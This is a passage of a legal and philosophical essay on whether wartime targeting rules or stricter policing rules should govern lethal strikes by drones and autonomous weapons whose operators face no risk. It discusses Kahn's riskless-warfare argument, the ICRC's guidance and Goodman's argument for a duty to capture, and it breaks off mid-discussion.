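# Which legal standards should govern lethal force by autonomous systems that face no risk

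## How do the rules on killing differ between war and policing?

International law has two sets of rules on when agents of a state may kill. The law of war (also called international humanitarian law) binds the parties to an armed conflict, meaning force between states or protracted fighting with an organised armed group. It allows a soldier to kill an enemy fighter because he is an enemy fighter. Human rights law, the treaties and custom that protect the right to life, applies in both peacetime and war. Its standard for policing is much stricter. An officer may kill only as a last resort, to stop a threat to someone's life.

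States wrote the law of war on the assumption that armies must use force to defeat each other, and human rights law to protect people from abuse by their own governments. In many recent conflicts armies both fight and police, and remote weapons have made the two harder to separate. On 3 January 2020 the operators of an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani on a road near Baghdad airport. Nine other people died, and the operators never left the United States. Enemark (2023) recounts in *Moralities of Drone Violence* that American officials described the strike both as defence against attacks Soleimani was planning and as justice for deaths he had already caused. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, doubted that the law of war applied. She judged the strike by human rights law and thought it unlawful.

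Nobody on that road could have harmed the operators. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether an attacker who faces no risk should have to meet the policing standard even in a war.

The aircraft over Baghdad, an MQ-9 Reaper, is a remotely piloted drone, meaning an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle for which a human operator decides on attacks from a distance. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human action once activated. Some newer drones can navigate or refuel in mid-air by themselves, partly because signals to and from a distant operator can lag by several seconds. They are still remotely piloted drones as long as a person decides on each attack.

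### The wartime targeting rules

The law of war permits attacks on fighters because of who they are. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, lists the lawful targets in its online casebook as combatants, fighters, military objectives, and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities. Combatants are members of a state's armed forces. Fighters, in the usual legal sense, are members of an armed group whose continuous function is to fight. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they are directly taking part. Combatants and fighters may be attacked at any time, even when asleep, until they are out of the fight (*hors de combat*), which means captured, surrendering or disabled by wounds.

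Gaggioli, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, compared the two standards in a report on a meeting of 22 practitioners and academics in Geneva in January 2012. The ICRC has since pointed out that the report records a debate and that it gave its own views later, in 2015. The comparison is still useful because lawyers use the same words in both settings with different meanings.

Necessity, in war, means force that is useful for defeating the enemy and that no other rule forbids. Nobody has to show that killing this particular fighter is necessary, since the law presumes it. Nor does he have to pose an imminent danger to anyone. (Whether a soldier who could safely capture a fighter must do so is a matter of long dispute.)

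In war, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule does not count the life of the targeted fighter. Precautions in attack are also for the benefit of civilians, and require a commander to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare them.

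Soldiers in wars between states have a further privilege. No court may try them for ordinary fighting, and if captured they go home when the war ends. Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, attributes this to their moral innocence, since they kill as agents of their state and so do not commit murder. In policing, the suspect may be guilty of a crime and is therefore entitled to arrest and trial. Gross concludes that the two justifications for killing are incompatible. A state that chooses to kill a man because of his crimes is following the logic of policing and owes him due process.

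In a civil war, a government may attack members of armed groups as fighters. Because the law of war gives them no combatant status, the government may also prosecute those it captures under its own criminal law for having fought.

### The policing rules

Human rights treaties forbid "arbitrary" killing but mostly don't define the word. Courts and UN bodies have worked out what it means, often drawing on the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), non-binding standards that a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. The principles also cover soldiers who exercise police powers, and principle 8 rules out any exception for political instability or public emergency.

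Principle 9 lists the cases in which an officer may fire at a person at all:

- in self-defence, or in defence of others, against an imminent threat of death or serious injury
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life
- to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape.

In each case, less extreme means must be insufficient. Under a stricter rule, shooting to kill is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Christof Heyns, Callamard's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, called this the "protect life" principle, under which an official may intentionally take a life only to save another. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), which interprets the right to life in the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, contains the same rule and requires that the threat be imminent.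 Heyns took imminence in self-defence to mean "a matter of seconds, not hours".

Necessity and proportionality mean different things in policing than in war. In policing, force is necessary only if no milder means could replace it. It is proportionate only if the threat the target poses justifies the harm to anyone, including the target. If only a bullet could stop a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, shooting him would be necessary but disproportionate, so the officer must let him escape.

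Under policing rules, a threat to the officer is a ground for firing. Principle 10 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms requires officers to give a clear warning before they shoot, unless doing so would unduly put them at risk. Principle 2 calls for shields, helmets, bullet-proof vests and bullet-proof vehicles, so that officers have less need to use weapons of any kind. Distance gives a remote operator the same kind of protection, so an operator on another continent cannot claim self-defence or skip a warning for their own safety.

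The duty to avoid killing also applies to the planning of an operation. The leading case is *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. In March 1988 in Gibraltar, soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces unit, shot dead Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, who were members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had left a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. In fact the three were unarmed and had no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

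The Court did not fault the soldiers, because they honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire to save lives, and such a belief can justify lethal force even if it is mistaken. But it found that the authorities had not run the operation so as "to minimise, to the greatest extent possible, recourse to lethal force". They had let the three suspects cross the border, although they had photographs of them and an arrest group nearby. They had also passed on working hypotheses as certainties. A soldier glanced over the car and reported a suspected bomb, but the soldiers who fired understood that there definitely was one. Those soldiers had been trained to keep firing until the target was dead, which left no room for error by those directing the operation.

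The Court held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the three suspects' right to life, but it awarded their families no damages because the three had been intending to plant a bomb. The dissenting judges warned against hindsight and argued that an arrest at the border might have collapsed for lack of evidence, leaving the IRA free to try again. They disputed only the majority's judgment of how this operation was planned. The relevance of planning is now settled law at the Court, which has since examined it in many cases, including some that arose from armed conflict.

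### Gaggioli's five tests

In *Lethal Force and Drones*, Gaggioli (2015) groups these rules into five tests, ordered by the stages of an operation, from its legal basis to the investigation afterwards.

1. Legality. Did a suitable national law govern the use of force, and had the state trained and equipped its officials to use as little lethal force as possible? The law must be public.
2. Precaution. When officials planned the operation, did they try to minimise the chance of lethal force, and the risk of death and injury?
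3. Necessity. At the moment of force, was this kind and degree of it absolutely necessary for a legitimate aim?
4. Proportionality. Was the expected harm to the suspect and to bystanders in proportion to the seriousness of the threat and to the aim?
5. Accountability. After a death or serious injury, did the state conduct an effective investigation? Investigators must be independent and reasonably prompt, and relatives must have a chance to take part.

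Gaggioli thinks that strikes by large armed drones have the most trouble meeting the requirement of precaution. If planners set out to kill a suspect and never consider arresting him, what happens in the last few seconds can hardly make the operation lawful. She thinks planners may leave out arrest only if neither the state sending the drone nor the state where the suspect is located has any control over the area, and nobody could arrest him before he carries out the threat.

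Gaggioli's account of policing differs most sharply from the wartime rules in its treatment of threats. She holds that a person becomes a threat to life only through his own conduct, not through membership of a dangerous group. In her example, police may, as a last resort, shoot a hired killer to prevent the murder, but they may not shoot the client who paid him unless the client violently resists arrest. Under the law of war, the question would be whether each man belonged to an enemy force or was taking a direct part in the fighting. Gaggioli also argues that low cost and officer safety are not enough to justify police reliance on drones where they fail to minimise death and injury.

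### A man asleep in a farmhouse

Suppose a member of an armed group in a civil war is asleep in a farmhouse in government-held territory, with two civilians in the house. A remotely piloted drone circles overhead. Its operators are sure who he is and have a missile ready, but they can keep watching for many hours, and a team of soldiers could reach the farm by road before morning.

| Fact | Under the wartime targeting rules | Under the policing rules |
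|---|---|---|
| He is a fighter in the armed group | Makes him a lawful target | Not enough; his own conduct must threaten life |
| He is asleep | Makes no difference, since he is not out of the fight | Close to decisive, since he threatens nobody at the moment |
| Two civilians are in the house | The strike is unlawful if the expected harm to them is excessive | The operation must avoid harm to them as far as possible |
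| The operators can wait | Counts for the civilians, who may leave | Counts for him too, since waiting allows an arrest |
| Soldiers could reach the farm | Bears only on the disputed duty to capture | They must try to arrest him |
| The operators are in no danger | Does not affect his status as a target | Rules out self-defence as a ground for firing |

The rules of war and the rules of policing depend on different facts. If the civilians walk out to the fields at dawn, the main legal obstacle to a strike under the rules of war is gone. Nothing important has changed under the policing rules, because the man is still asleep. Suppose he then wakes, loads explosives into a car and drives towards a crowded market, and no soldier or police officer can reach him in time. The policing rules might then allow the operators to fire, if no milder means would work and the road around him is clear. Under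 the rules of war he was a lawful target all along, and his drive only adds to the military advantage of stopping him.

Lawyers disagree about which set of rules governs such a case. The experts at the Geneva meeting debated a similar one, in which a fighter is asleep at home with his family in a part of the country under government control. A narrow majority chose the wartime rules, arguing that the law of war is the more specific law for armed conflict and that the man's status as a fighter is decisive. The minority answered that every other fact favored the policing rules, since he was not fighting, he was isolated, and soldiers could feasibly capture him. All agreed that if the sleeper were a civilian who had taken part in the fighting in the past, soldiers could not shoot him on sight and would have to capture him.

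Human rights bodies have tended towards the minority's answer. In the *Guerrero* case of 1982, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Colombian police had violated the right to life when they lay in wait at a house in Bogotá and killed unarmed people they took for guerrillas, without giving them a warning or a chance to surrender. Some of the Geneva experts who preferred the wartime rules gave such decisions little weight, particularly those of the European Court, which has usually decided these cases without applying the law of war. The 22 experts spoke in a personal capacity and cannot settle the law, but their close split suggests that it is open, at least for fighters found at home in government-held territory.

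The practical gap was smaller than the legal one. Most of those who favoured the wartime rules thought a reasonable commander would probably still order a capture if there was little or no risk to the mission or the operating forces, because it might bring intelligence and goodwill. They regarded this as policy, not law.

### Four meanings of "no risk"

That last condition mentions two kinds of risk, and an argument about remote weapons needs at least four.

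- No risk to the operator. The person who controls the weapon is out of reach of the people under attack, as the Reaper's crew was in the Soleimani strike.
- No risk to the unit. Nobody else on the attacker's side is within reach either. This is often false when the operator is perfectly safe. Because of the signal delay, the United States has had crews at bases abroad handle take-offs and landings, close to the runway. Drones also fly in support of troops on the ground: Enemark notes that France's first drone strike, in late 2019, came to the aid of commandos under attack in central Mali.
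- No risk to the mission. The operation will succeed. A safe operator may still lose the man in the farmhouse by waiting. Soldiers sent to arrest him may control the house and not the village around it, and other fighters may come to his rescue.
- No risk to the state's own population. The man, if left alive, will not go on to kill people whom the state has a duty to protect. Governments usually defend strikes by denying exactly this. President Trump justified the killing of Soleimani partly as an action to save American lives.

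Under the policing rules, danger to the operator or the unit can justify a shot in self-defence. Danger to the population can justify a shot in defence of others if the danger is imminent and no milder means will stop it. The risk that the mission will fail and the suspect will escape does not by itself justify a shot, unless his escape would put lives in grave danger.

The moral and legal dispute is about risk-free force, meaning force used when the people under attack cannot harm the attacker's personnel during the operation. The term refers to risk to the operator and the unit, not to the mission or the population. In practice, this risk is a matter of degree. A launch crew at a foreign air base faces a real risk from an enemy with long-range missiles but almost none from a man asleep in a farmhouse. An autonomous weapon can remove the operator from the controls, but someone still has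 to bring it within range and launch it.

Under the current wartime targeting rules, none of the four risks determines whether a fighter is a lawful target. The rules apply because there is an armed conflict, and they make the man in the farmhouse a lawful target because of the group he belongs to. The soldier who creeps up to the house at night, and may die doing it, has the same permission to kill him as the operator who watches on a screen thousands of miles away. Is the operator's safety a reason to withdraw that permission and apply the policing rules instead?

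## Does the right to kill in war depend on shared risk?

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the Yale legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that a force that fights without risk to itself can no longer claim a soldier's ordinary permission to kill. Without shared risk, he wrote, "warfare must become policing". He was writing after the Kosovo war of 1999, which NATO fought from the air and mostly from high altitude. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, calls it the first American war without a single combat casualty. Accidents and friendly fire caused the only American deaths.

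### Kahn's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Enemy soldiers are often morally innocent. Many are conscripts, and hardly any of them chose the war.
2. Killing an innocent person is normally murder, so soldiers need a special licence to do it. That licence is self-defence: each may kill the other because the other may kill him.
3. The licence lasts only as long as the danger is mutual.
4. A force that its enemy cannot hurt therefore has no licence to kill the enemy's soldiers.
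5. If such a force must still act, it has to act as police do, and use violence only against people who have done wrong.

Kahn calls this a paradox because every competent army tries to make itself safe. As Simpson (2015) puts it in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, an army that successfully protects its own people loses its justification for killing the other side's. Kahn also thought policing would need different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

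The first two steps draw heavily on Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher whose account of war is the starting point for most later writers. Walzer argues that political leaders begin wars and that soldiers, often very young, fight them out of obedience, fear or patriotism. A soldier can recognise his enemy as someone much like himself, caught in a war that neither of them made. Neither is a criminal as long as he follows the rules of war, even if his government is committing a crime by fighting. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers.

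According to Lazar's summary in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Walzer holds that two innocent people may kill each other in war because people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Kaempf adds that this also explains why soldiers may not kill civilians or prisoners, who are unarmed, so nobody can plead self-defence against them. Kahn extends that protection to soldiers who have weapons but cannot reach their attackers with them. If fighters no longer pose a threat, he wrote, "they are no more appropriate targets than non-combatants".

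Walzer himself does not draw this conclusion. He pointed out that the United Nations called its war in Korea a "police action" but that it was still a war, because the soldiers on both sides were moral equals whatever their governments had done. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (2016), he wrote that the moral constraints "don't change when drones are the weapon of choice". He worried that because drones are easy to use and cost their owner little, states would use them more and more and be tempted to loosen the rules as they did. He thought American presidents had already loosened them without public debate. For him, the attacker's safety is a reason for closer scrutiny under the same standard.

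### Snipers, gunners and submarine crews

Soldiers killed from safety long before drones. Snipers shoot people who are unaware of them, gunners shell people many miles away, and submarine crews may sink ships that cannot hit back. Few people consider this murder. If soldiers had the right to kill only people who put them in danger, much of ordinary warfare would be ruled out, including every attack on sleeping troops.

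Kahn's defenders can reply in part that submariners, snipers and gunners were not very safe. Most of the men who served in German submarines in the Second World War died in it. But this reply does not cover a single shot or shell that a sniper or gunner fires from safety. His defenders need some way to say that a soldier can fire safely while still being at risk in the war as a whole.

In *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), Neil Renic considers the risk that each force as a whole imposes on the other, which he calls structural reciprocal risk. A soldier asleep in a barracks and the driver of a supply lorry threaten nobody at that moment, but just war theory lets soldiers attack them because they belong to an army that threatens the attacker's army. Renic argues that this justification disappears under radical asymmetry, when one side fights with almost no danger to its own people anywhere in the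 conflict zone. His objection applies to a campaign that a state conducts entirely by drone against people who can never harm its forces, but not to a safe sniper in a dangerous war.

Renic tests this against history. He compares drones with sniping and with bombing from crewed aircraft, both of which gave one side a new way of killing in relative safety, and both of which armies came to accept. Judged by the warrior ethos, the soldier's own code of honour, he expects drones to go the same way. Judged by just war theory he thinks they cannot, at least when a state uses nothing else. He goes through what he takes to be its three main versions and finds shared risk in each. Walzer's allows members of one army to kill members of the other as a class. The revisionist version, whose best-known defender is Jeff McMahan, asks which individuals have made themselves liable to attack. In the contractarian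 version the rules are a bargain, in which both sides accept limits to avoid total war. (The bargain looks least secure under radical asymmetry, since a side that cannot be hurt has little to gain from it.)

This claim is much narrower than Kahn's, and few conflicts meet the condition. The operators who carried out the strike on Soleimani were out of reach, but five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Even in the Kosovo war, Serbian air defences shot down two American aircraft, though rescuers recovered both pilots.

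Whether a war looks riskless depends on when the deaths are counted, as Kaempf's own figures show. Forty American soldiers died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, eight of them in combat. In Iraq, 139 died between the invasion and President Bush's "mission accomplished" speech on 1 May 2003, 31 of them in combat. Kaempf takes this as evidence that the United States can overthrow a government at almost no risk. But by August 2012 the deaths had reached 1,961 in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. Those totals are low for wars of that length, as Kaempf says. Still, anyone who had declared the Iraq war riskless in May 2003 would have been badly wrong. Any legal rule that relies on risk faces this difficulty in measuring it.

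Paul Vicars, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, accepts most of Renic's description of drone campaigns but disputes the conclusion that radical asymmetry threatens the coherence of the moral rules of war. Vicars replies that if a campaign is too one-sided to be a war, the rules of war don't apply to it, so the fault lies with officials who invoke them and not with the rules. He notes that the Obama administration often defended drone strikes by saying that the particular person posed a direct and significant threat, which is closer to how police justify a shooting. Vicars seems right about the source of the incoherence, but the practical result is nearly the same, because both writers think people should distrust a government that uses warlike justifications for a campaign of this kind.

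Renic also warns that a weaker side that cannot hit soldiers will turn to civilians. Vicars thinks this may get the order wrong, since states often send drones after armed groups because those groups already attack civilians. Neither offers much evidence. But Vicars's version raises a difficulty for the whole idea of reciprocity, because a group that plants bombs on trains is dangerous even if it will never harm a drone operator.

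### Defending somebody else

Suppose soldiers are burning a village while a bomber flies overhead, out of range of their weapons. If bombing the soldiers is the only way to save the villagers, most people would say that the crew may do it, without first flying lower to put themselves in danger. Policing rules likewise allow an officer who is in no danger to shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage.

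Step 2 of Kahn's argument is therefore too narrow, because defending life can justify killing even when the attacker's own life is not at stake. Kahn could widen the step so that soldiers may kill people who threaten *somebody*, but then the attacker's own safety would no longer determine whether the killing is permitted. A soldier in a trench and a remote operator in Nevada would both be allowed to kill a conscript who threatens villagers, and neither would be allowed to kill one who threatens nobody.

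McMahan goes further and rejects the moral equality of soldiers. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that a person is liable to attack if he is responsible for an unjust threat. A soldier who resists an invasion endangers the invaders but does not wrong them, so they have no right to kill him. The invading soldier is liable because he bears some responsibility for a wrongful attack. On this theory, it makes no difference in principle whether the defender is at risk. An invader who faces no risk also does nothing worse to the man he kills than an invader who risks his life, since both kill someone who is not liable.

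Simpson thinks a version of Kahn's paradox arises even here. He describes McMahan as permitting a soldier on the just side to kill an aggressor who poses an imminent lethal threat. Once better technology makes that threat negligible, killing the aggressor is no longer justifiable, even though he fights for an unjust cause.

That holds if the only lives at stake are those of the well-protected soldiers, but it fails where the aggressor also threatens civilians or poorly armed allies. Simpson is still partly right, since any theory that justifies killing by the need to prevent harm gives a weaker justification as the harm shrinks, and this happens to resemble the policing rules. But the justification depends on the total threat to everyone, of which the threat to the attacker is only one part.

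McMahan also objects to how NATO kept its forces safe in the Kosovo war, but his concern is for civilians. The bombing would have killed fewer of them if the pilots had flown lower and NATO had also sent ground troops. The civilians who died because NATO chose otherwise included ethnic Albanians, whom it said it had come to protect. So there are moral limits on what an army may do to protect its own soldiers, and they exist for the sake of bystanders. These limits don't cover the Serbian soldier in his barracks, whom Kahn wanted to protect.

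### Must a state keep its soldiers safe?

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, treats the absence of risk as a reason to use drones. In *Moral Predators* (2010), he argues that it is wrong for a commander to expose soldiers to a risk of death that serves no purpose. If a drone can carry out a justified attack as well as a crewed aircraft can, the state has a duty to send the drone. Strawser compares drones to the robots that armies use to defuse bombs. Daniel Statman, an Israeli philosopher, also defends drones, and denies that enemy fighters are entitled to an opponent they can attack.

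Others think the inequality does matter. Simpson lists Kahn, Robert Sparrow, Jai Galliott, Charles Dunlap, Uwe Steinhoff and himself as having defended some form of the claim that a large gap in strength narrows the range of justified killing. Their reasons differ, and Galliott's concerns the decision to go to war, which a state may take only as a last resort. He argues that a very powerful state will nearly always have some other way to answer an attack by a weak one, so it can seldom claim that full-scale war was the last resort. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu start from a similar observation but welcome drones, because they think states that need not fear losing soldiers will be readier to stop atrocities abroad. Which of them is right depends on which wars safer states would actually start, and we cannot settle that with a theory of killing in war.

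Strawser's principle is hard to reject, but it does less against Kahn's argument than it may seem to. It says that a state carrying out a justified killing should not endanger its own people needlessly, while Kahn disputes whether the killing is justified. A state could accept both views. It could owe its pilots the safety of a drone and, because it has one, owe the person it targets more restraint. Strawser does defeat the cruder idea that attackers should take on danger to make killing fair. If Kahn's argument implied that the Reaper's crew should fly in a crewed aircraft, that would be a good reason to reject it, but Kahn concludes that the crew should follow different rules.

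### Would policing be the right alternative?

Even if an army that faces no risk loses its licence to kill, it does not necessarily gain a police officer's authority. Simpson gives the example of a strong side that is the aggressor, such as a great power that occupies a weak neighbour. Kahn's scheme would treat the occupiers as police and the people resisting them as criminals, even though the occupiers have no right to use force of any kind.

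Simpson then supposes that the weak side is the aggressor. Its troops have gathered in a camp near the strong state's border, or near one of its embassies, but have not yet attacked. An army at war could bomb the camp, but police could not, just as they could not blow up a building because everyone inside was planning a killing spree. Police would have to go in and make arrests, or wait for the violence to start. If the troops would rather fight than submit, either course would put the strong state's personnel at risk again.

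The case for policing is self-defeating, because the weak side's fighters pose no threat only while the strong side uses its full military advantage against them. If it stops, they become a threat again. Simpson thinks it "almost perverse" to demand that the strong side police when the weak side is the unjust aggressor, and he expects that a conflict in which one side polices and the other fights would last longer and kill more people on both sides. He bases this on how the two sides would be likely to behave and gives no casualty figures. His guess is plausible for an armed camp but much weaker for a man alone in a farmhouse whom soldiers can reach by road before morning, since they could surround him in numbers and a drone could watch the approach.

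The objection also depends on the limits of current technology. Simpson imagines "super soldiers", citing research such as that of MIT's Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, which aims at body armour and life-support systems that would protect a soldier against bullets, blast, fire and chemical agents. If it succeeded, soldiers on the ground would be nearly as safe as a drone operator and could walk up to an enemy fighter and arrest him. The strong state would then have no good reason to refuse the duties of policing, provided it had a just cause. Simpson wrote about people, but his reasoning also applies to machines, since a ground robot that could detain a fighter would remove the same excuse.

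Kahn later became less confident that killing without shared risk should be seen as policing. In *Imagining Warfare* (2013), he treats war and law enforcement as two ways of seeing the person whom a state kills. The enemy in war is a member of a group, who is not guilty of anything and may fight back. The criminal is an individual who has done wrong, has no right to resist arrest and is entitled to a trial. In a drone strike, officials single out the target by name or behaviour because of what they think he has done or will do, as they would a criminal. They then kill him on sight, as they would an enemy, with no trial and no chance to fight back. Kahn concludes that such killing is neither war nor law enforcement, and that it has more in common with the secret elimination of people whom a state finds dangerous.

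This describes how drone strikes fit, or fail to fit, inherited ideas, but it does not identify the rules that should apply instead. Governments may find the gap convenient. *The Enduring Problem of 'Grey' Drone Violence* (2021) argues that successive American administrations have been unwilling or unable to assign covert strikes outside war zones to either category, which leaves them in a grey area beyond the ordinary reach of both bodies of law. The philosopher Kling asks a related question, whether one side can be at war with people who have no means of fighting back. She leaves open whether such slaughter could ever be justified, and expects that military technology will soon force people to decide.

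The word "war" matters less in law than in these arguments, because the law of war applies to any armed conflict, even a one-sided one.

### What soldiers can know about the people they kill

Kahn, Walzer and McMahan all look for something about the enemy soldier, or about his relation to the attacker, that makes it right to kill him. In *Limiting the Killing in War*, Janina Dill and Henry Shue argue that this is a mistake, because rules for a typical war cannot depend on the moral status of individuals. A soldier usually cannot find out whether an enemy volunteered or was forced to serve, or whether that enemy has ever fired his weapon. Often he cannot be sure that his own side's cause is just. A rule to kill only those who deserved it would give him no guidance.

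Dill and Shue propose to regulate fighting by military necessity, which they interpret using what they call the St. Petersburg assumption. The name comes from an 1868 declaration in which states said that the only legitimate object of war was to weaken the enemy's military forces. If that is enough to win, nothing justifies deliberately attacking anyone else. Soldiers may attack fighters and must spare civilians because this distinction limits the killing and soldiers can usually tell the two groups apart. Dill and Shue think many of the fighters killed under this rule did not deserve to die, but they defend it as morally preferable to the alternatives that Walzer and McMahan offer.

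On this view Kahn's argument fails, because the permission to kill never rested on mutual danger and so does not end when the danger is no longer mutual. The infantryman and the drone operator have the same permission because neither can judge the people they aim at.

A drone operator who has filmed a farmhouse from 15,000 feet for four days knows when the man inside sleeps, who brings him food, whether he carries a rifle, and whether the children leave the house in the morning. She still cannot tell whether he joined the armed group willingly or how much responsibility he bears for its crimes, so McMahan's question is as hard for her to answer as it is for a soldier in a trench.

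But the policing rules do not depend on the target's guilt. Whether a gunman is wicked, coerced or insane, a police officer needs to know only whether he is about to kill someone and whether anything short of shooting him would stop it. Long surveillance is a good way to collect these facts about conduct and circumstances, so it may weaken the case for applying the wartime rules to a particular strike, even though it does little to help those who want soldiers to judge guilt.

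Surveillance can make people confident about things they don't know. The authorities in the Gibraltar case were watching the three suspects and were still wrong about the bomb. That is a reason to be cautious about killing people based on surveillance, and it hardly supports a more permissive rule.

A more serious doubt is that if a commander loses part of his permission to kill by learning more about his targets, he has a reason to learn less. The duty to verify targets limits this, but it only requires him to establish that a man is a fighter, not to find out whether the man is asleep or alone. Dill and Shue could also reply that a rule of war has to work for all the soldiers who must apply it, most of whom will never have four days of film.

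They wrote about typical wars, though, and it is not typical for a drone to follow a lone man for days, far from any fighting. The law of war also already makes exceptions based on what a soldier can see. A soldier may shoot at an enemy position without knowing who is in it, but he must hold his fire if a man comes out with his hands up. Treating other facts the same way, such as a clear and safe opportunity to arrest someone, would extend a familiar kind of rule. The dispute over capture is about whether present law goes that far.

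Drone operators often have both knowledge of their targets and safety from them, but either can exist without the other. Infantry under fire may see the enemy clearly through a small drone overhead, while a warship's crew may fire a missile at a set of coordinates and know nothing about the people there. If knowledge is what matters, the infantry have the stronger reason to discriminate between one fighter and another, and the ship's crew, though safe, have almost none. Safety still matters somewhat, because people who are not in danger can wait and learn more before they fire. An infantryman who hesitates may die, whereas a drone operator who hesitates loses at most her target, although the people he means to attack may be harmed by the delay.

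Autonomous weapons could completely separate an attacker's safety from its knowledge of the target. A munition might circle over a valley and dive at anything with the outline of a tank. Its users would be as safe as the Reaper's crew, so on Kahn's argument the policing rules should apply to them too. But nobody would have watched the men inside the tank or would know whether they were preparing to attack, trying to surrender or asleep. On the argument from knowledge, such a weapon would stay under the wartime rules unless its sensors, or other surveillance by the force that launched it, revealed as much about those men as four days of film reveal about the man in the farmhouse.

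## Must a safe attacker capture rather than kill under the law of war?

Kahn thought an army that its enemy cannot hurt should follow different rules. Part of what he wanted may already be law, because the law of war sometimes requires more of an attacker who faces little risk. It clearly does so to protect civilians near the target. Lawyers have argued, especially since 2009, about whether it also forbids killing a fighter whom the attacker could safely capture.

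### The ICRC's test of actual necessity

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. In Section IX, it concludes that an attacker may use no more force against a person who is a lawful target than is "actually necessary" to achieve a legitimate military aim in the situation at hand.

On the traditional view, the law presumes that killing a fighter is necessary. The ICRC instead argues that an attacker may do only what the situation requires, even where no specific rule restrains him. It reasons that the treaties protect some people from attack but nowhere grant a right to kill the others. To fill this gap, it turns to two principles behind the detailed rules. Military necessity permits only the force an army needs to make the enemy submit as early as possible and with the least loss of life. Humanity forbids any suffering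 or destruction beyond that.

One of its examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information by phone to an attacking air force. He is probably a lawful target, but if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him with no extra risk to themselves or to people nearby. Another is an insurgent commander who leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-held territory, much like the man in the farmhouse. He remains a lawful target, though government forces may be able to capture him without lethal force.

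The ICRC did not expect its test to change much in large battles between organised armies. It expected the test to matter more as an army gains control over the area, and perhaps to be decisive when soldiers pursue selected individuals in conditions like those of peacetime policing. It also accepted that soldiers "can hardly be required to take additional risks" to capture an armed enemy alive.

Section IX of the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* (2008) is not binding. The ICRC presents its recommendations as its institutional position on how to interpret existing law, and says it is not trying to change that law. Some of the experts it consulted held that an attacker may kill only where capture is impossible, while others held that the law of war contains no duty to capture. Reeves and Thurnher (2013), in *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, report that many experts withdrew their support when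 the ICRC insisted on the section, and that the strongest opposition came from experts representing the states most involved in fighting.

The experts agreed more about what soldiers should do. According to the ICRC, none of them claimed that soldiers must accept greater risks to save an enemy fighter's life, or that soldiers could lawfully kill him where there was manifestly no military need.

### Goodman's argument from the treaties

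The ICRC had relied mostly on general principles. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, saw this as a weakness and looked for the duty in the text of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. He argues that soldiers may not kill an enemy when killing is manifestly unnecessary, that is, when they could clearly put him out of the fight just as easily, and without endangering themselves, by wounding or capturing him.

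In one of Goodman's examples, a special forces unit enters a house and finds the military commander it is looking for in the shower, with his back turned. The soldiers could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the back of the head. In another, a fighter with a handgun is stuck at the bottom of a well with no food or rope. The soldiers above have plenty of time, but they drop three grenades on him. Goodman also asks whether Yemen's government could have the CIA bomb a militant's house to avoid the political consequences of detaining him, even though local forces could easily arrest him. Goodman's rule would forbid this, since killing the man would bring no military advantage over arresting him.

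Goodman finds direct support for the duty in Article 35 of the Protocol, which prohibits weapons and methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. He traces this rule to the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration, in which states accepted that disabling enemy soldiers is enough and that weapons that make death inevitable do more than is needed. In 1973 a group consisting mostly of government experts wrote that soldiers should not injure an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can stop by injuring him. Hans Blix, who led the Swedish delegation to the 1974 treaty talks, argued that an army must choose the less injurious of two roughly equivalent means of disabling an enemy, and the Swiss delegate agreed. Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, gave the idea its best-known wording, and the ICRC quoted him in 2009.

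Most of these statements concerned which weapons states should give up. A rule against firing an ordinary bullet at a man whom soldiers could arrest goes much further. In *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013), Kevin Jon Heller rejects that extension and denies that Article 35 supports a duty to capture. Goodman can reply that the article also covers "methods" of warfare, and that choosing to kill a man one could arrest is a method, but the states did not say this explicitly.

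The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven objected to Pictet's argument that a soldier cannot carry a different weapon for every degree of injury, as a golfer carries a bag of clubs. But Goodman points out that Kalshoven thought the argument carried full weight when addressed to the authorities who equip an army and to commanders who have a choice of weapons. Planners who follow one man for days and can choose between a missile and a raid are in the same position as those commanders.

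Goodman also relies on Article 41, which protects people who are out of the fight. It covers those who clearly express an intention to surrender, those too wounded or sick to defend themselves, and those "in the power of an adverse Party". In each case, the person must not commit hostile acts or try to escape. Because the article mentions surrender separately, Goodman reasons that a person can be in the enemy's power without having surrendered. An ICRC draft of 1973 had protected an enemy who "no longer has any means of defence". The ICRC's later commentary on the final text still counts a defenceless enemy as out of the fight, whether or not he has laid down his arms, and on this reading killing the man in the shower is a war crime.

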